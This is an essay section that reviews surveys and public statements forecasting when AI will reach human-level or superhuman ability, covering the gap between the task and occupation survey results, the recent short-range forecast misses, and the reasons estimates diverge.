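One person's prediction may be unusual, so researchers have also surveyed the field. The largest survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took place in October 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and another 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance of each, along with results from two earlier surveys.

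| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Practitioners' forecast of when AI could do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The gap between the two columns is strange. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the field's combined answers are inconsistent.

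Grace and colleagues don't know why the two groups' answers differed. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. The people who answered the occupation question had first estimated when machines would take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of the last job that machines would take over. Perhaps someone who hears "tasks" pictures a list of tests, which AI keeps passing, while someone who has just thought about a surgeon's day pictures everything that could go wrong. If so, the difference between the two groups resembles the difference between Hinton's prediction and radiologists' actual work.

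The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Some people gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success within set numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. For the task question, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. If such a small change doubles the distance, people probably have only a loose impression of it, and a median of 2047 is much less precise than it looks.

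Neither question was about ordinary competence. A machine that does every task better than human workers has to beat Dana and also the best surgeons and mathematicians. It could match Dana long before that, so it will probably reach her level much earlier than these dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer panel's answers from April and May 2026, which used a different definition. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, who have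 excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected it in 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

### How the short-range forecasts did

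Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same panel has also forecast events that have already happened. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 4% a year, and the event happened within about a year.

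Other forecasters did no better. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that one week before Alpöge released his proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

In the spring of 2026, the panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, almost reaching the experts' year-end forecast. METR now lists the model at about four hours.

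The forecasters expected slower progress than occurred every time, but all of these forecasts were about mathematics or software, where a computer can check the answer. They had been too optimistic about other things. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey to take longer than the earlier group had thought. They also listed wiring a house and solving a Millennium Prize problem among the few tasks that were probably more than ten years away. Three years later, AI has helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but it still can't replace an electrician for wiring a house.

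### The range of opinion in late 2026

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). One test he has proposed, which almost no human would pass, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

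Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis estimated in December 2025 that human-level AI was five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it would arrive around 2030. On those figures, the middle of his range moved from about 2033 to 2029, though other outlets give different earlier estimates. Part of his confidence comes from progress with agents. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistency as unsolved problems, so he presumably expects researchers to solve them soon.

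Shane Legg, his co-founder, has changed his mind much less. In 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI in about 2028, mainly because he thought computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. On 25 November 2026, according to the news site Digg, he gave a provisional 65% chance that minimal AGI, a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, will exist before 2028. Of these forecasts, his is the most relevant to whether AI could do an ordinary office job.

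Dwarkesh Patel had complained that models never learned how he wanted his work done, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in the autumn, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

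Mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 the models could barely solve problems from a school contest, and two years later they were answering questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can test whether a new training method works without a deep theory of why. He therefore expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years. Those systems would then make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

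In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He says a model could keep failing at everyday work until shortly before it overtook everyone. If so, a model's current failures in a stockroom would be a poor guide to when it will stop failing.

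The step from mathematics to AI research is the most doubtful part of the argument. Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define what counts as improvement, and that turning a vague goal into a measurement without loopholes is most of the work. Patel replied that researchers already have good measurements, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters a new video game. But the leading models, which now match people at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, still make too many mistakes in office work for people to stop checking it.

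Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this kind of runaway progress is only 10% to 20% likely in the next three years. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he doubts that AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data could keep speeding up their own development for long enough. His median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to direct robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

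Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side in that conversation, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, he and fellow forecaster Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

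Andrej Karpathy's view has changed considerably, though he has not given a new date. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents would need about a decade, and he called much of what the industry was promoting "slop". Ten weeks later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to use Claude to speed up the company's research (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). Agents had improved a great deal over those months.

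Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* covers a later post in which Karpathy tried to explain why people disagree so much. He wrote that a small group uses agents that finish in weeks what would have taken highly experienced specialists years, while most professionals still see only a modest benefit. Both groups may be judging accurately from their own experience.

Yann LeCun was still sceptical two days after the release of the Riemann proof. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his remarks along with replies that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless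 taxis already carry passengers. LeCun is right that the taxis work only in certain areas, but they are much closer to driving everywhere than they were five years ago.

The same day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the result was amazing but did not mean AGI had arrived. He argued that if it had, Claude would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. This is a weak argument about ordinary competence, because Dana could not have proved the hypothesis even with a guide. Claude's difficulties with her kind of work are much better evidence.

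| Who | What they are forecasting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (November 2026) | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Legg (November 2026) | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo (November 2026) | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
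| Patel (November 2026) | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel (April–May 2026) | Better than the 90th-percentile professional at most non-physical work | Median 2050, if it happens this century |

### Why the estimates go wrong

Part of the spread in the table comes from the middle column. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain much, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data can still reach very different conclusions.

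The programmer Steve Newman argued in 2023, in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Engineers could not find out how a driverless car would cope with windblown rubbish until it could stay in its lane. The cars had to drive many more miles before they encountered fire crews, or people who disabled them by putting traffic cones on the bonnet. One car drove into wet concrete. The cars were improving quickly, but the list of things they had to handle grew almost as fast.

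Newman thought that human-level AI was a problem of this kind. People once assumed that a machine would have to think in order to play chess, and learned otherwise only when a machine played well. He also noticed that the tasks AI had mastered by 2023 were all ones a new employee could do in the first five minutes, with no background knowledge and no need to revise the work. He compared AI to a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments, which is impressive but no reason to expect the player to win the Tour de France.

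Some researchers surveyed in 2016 about when human-level AI would arrive answered again in 2019, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. The expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. Since 2022, however, forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of experts it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years.

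Newman's predictions have a mixed record. He doubted that larger language models would acquire long-term memory, and they still lack the kind Dana uses. But agents now revise their work over many hours, and the driverless cars he said were not ready now give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. A fixed description of an ordinary worker avoids some of the difficulty he described, because the standard stays the same even if we keep noticing new things it includes.

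Sceptics often choose examples that soon become obsolete. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a far more powerful language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer a question about this by the end of the year. Sceptics look for vivid failures that anyone can test, but developers find such failures the easiest to fix. Folding laundry may also become an obsolete example. Davis's complaint about learning has lasted much longer because nobody has yet solved continual learning.

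Optimists tend to extend a trend beyond what it measures. Hinton did this when he extended progress in reading scans to the whole job of a radiologist. People who treat METR's time horizon as a measure of office work do the same, although horizons in real workplaces are far shorter. Patel's forecast similarly extends progress in mathematics to everything else, though he at least explains why he thinks the trend will carry over.

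Some forecasters also have a stake in the answer. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Sceptics have a stake too, since Marcus has money on his bet with Brundage and LeCun has started a company that builds AI in a different way. But an employer's interests can't fully explain these forecasts, because Hassabis, Legg and Erdil all work at Google DeepMind and their dates range from 2027 to 2040.

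Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts by which to judge forecasters' track records. Some of the forecasts in this section will come due by the end of 2027. Erdil's laundry robot forecast should be easy to judge, because anyone can time the robot against a person. Legg's will be harder, because people must first agree on which mental tasks a person can typically do.
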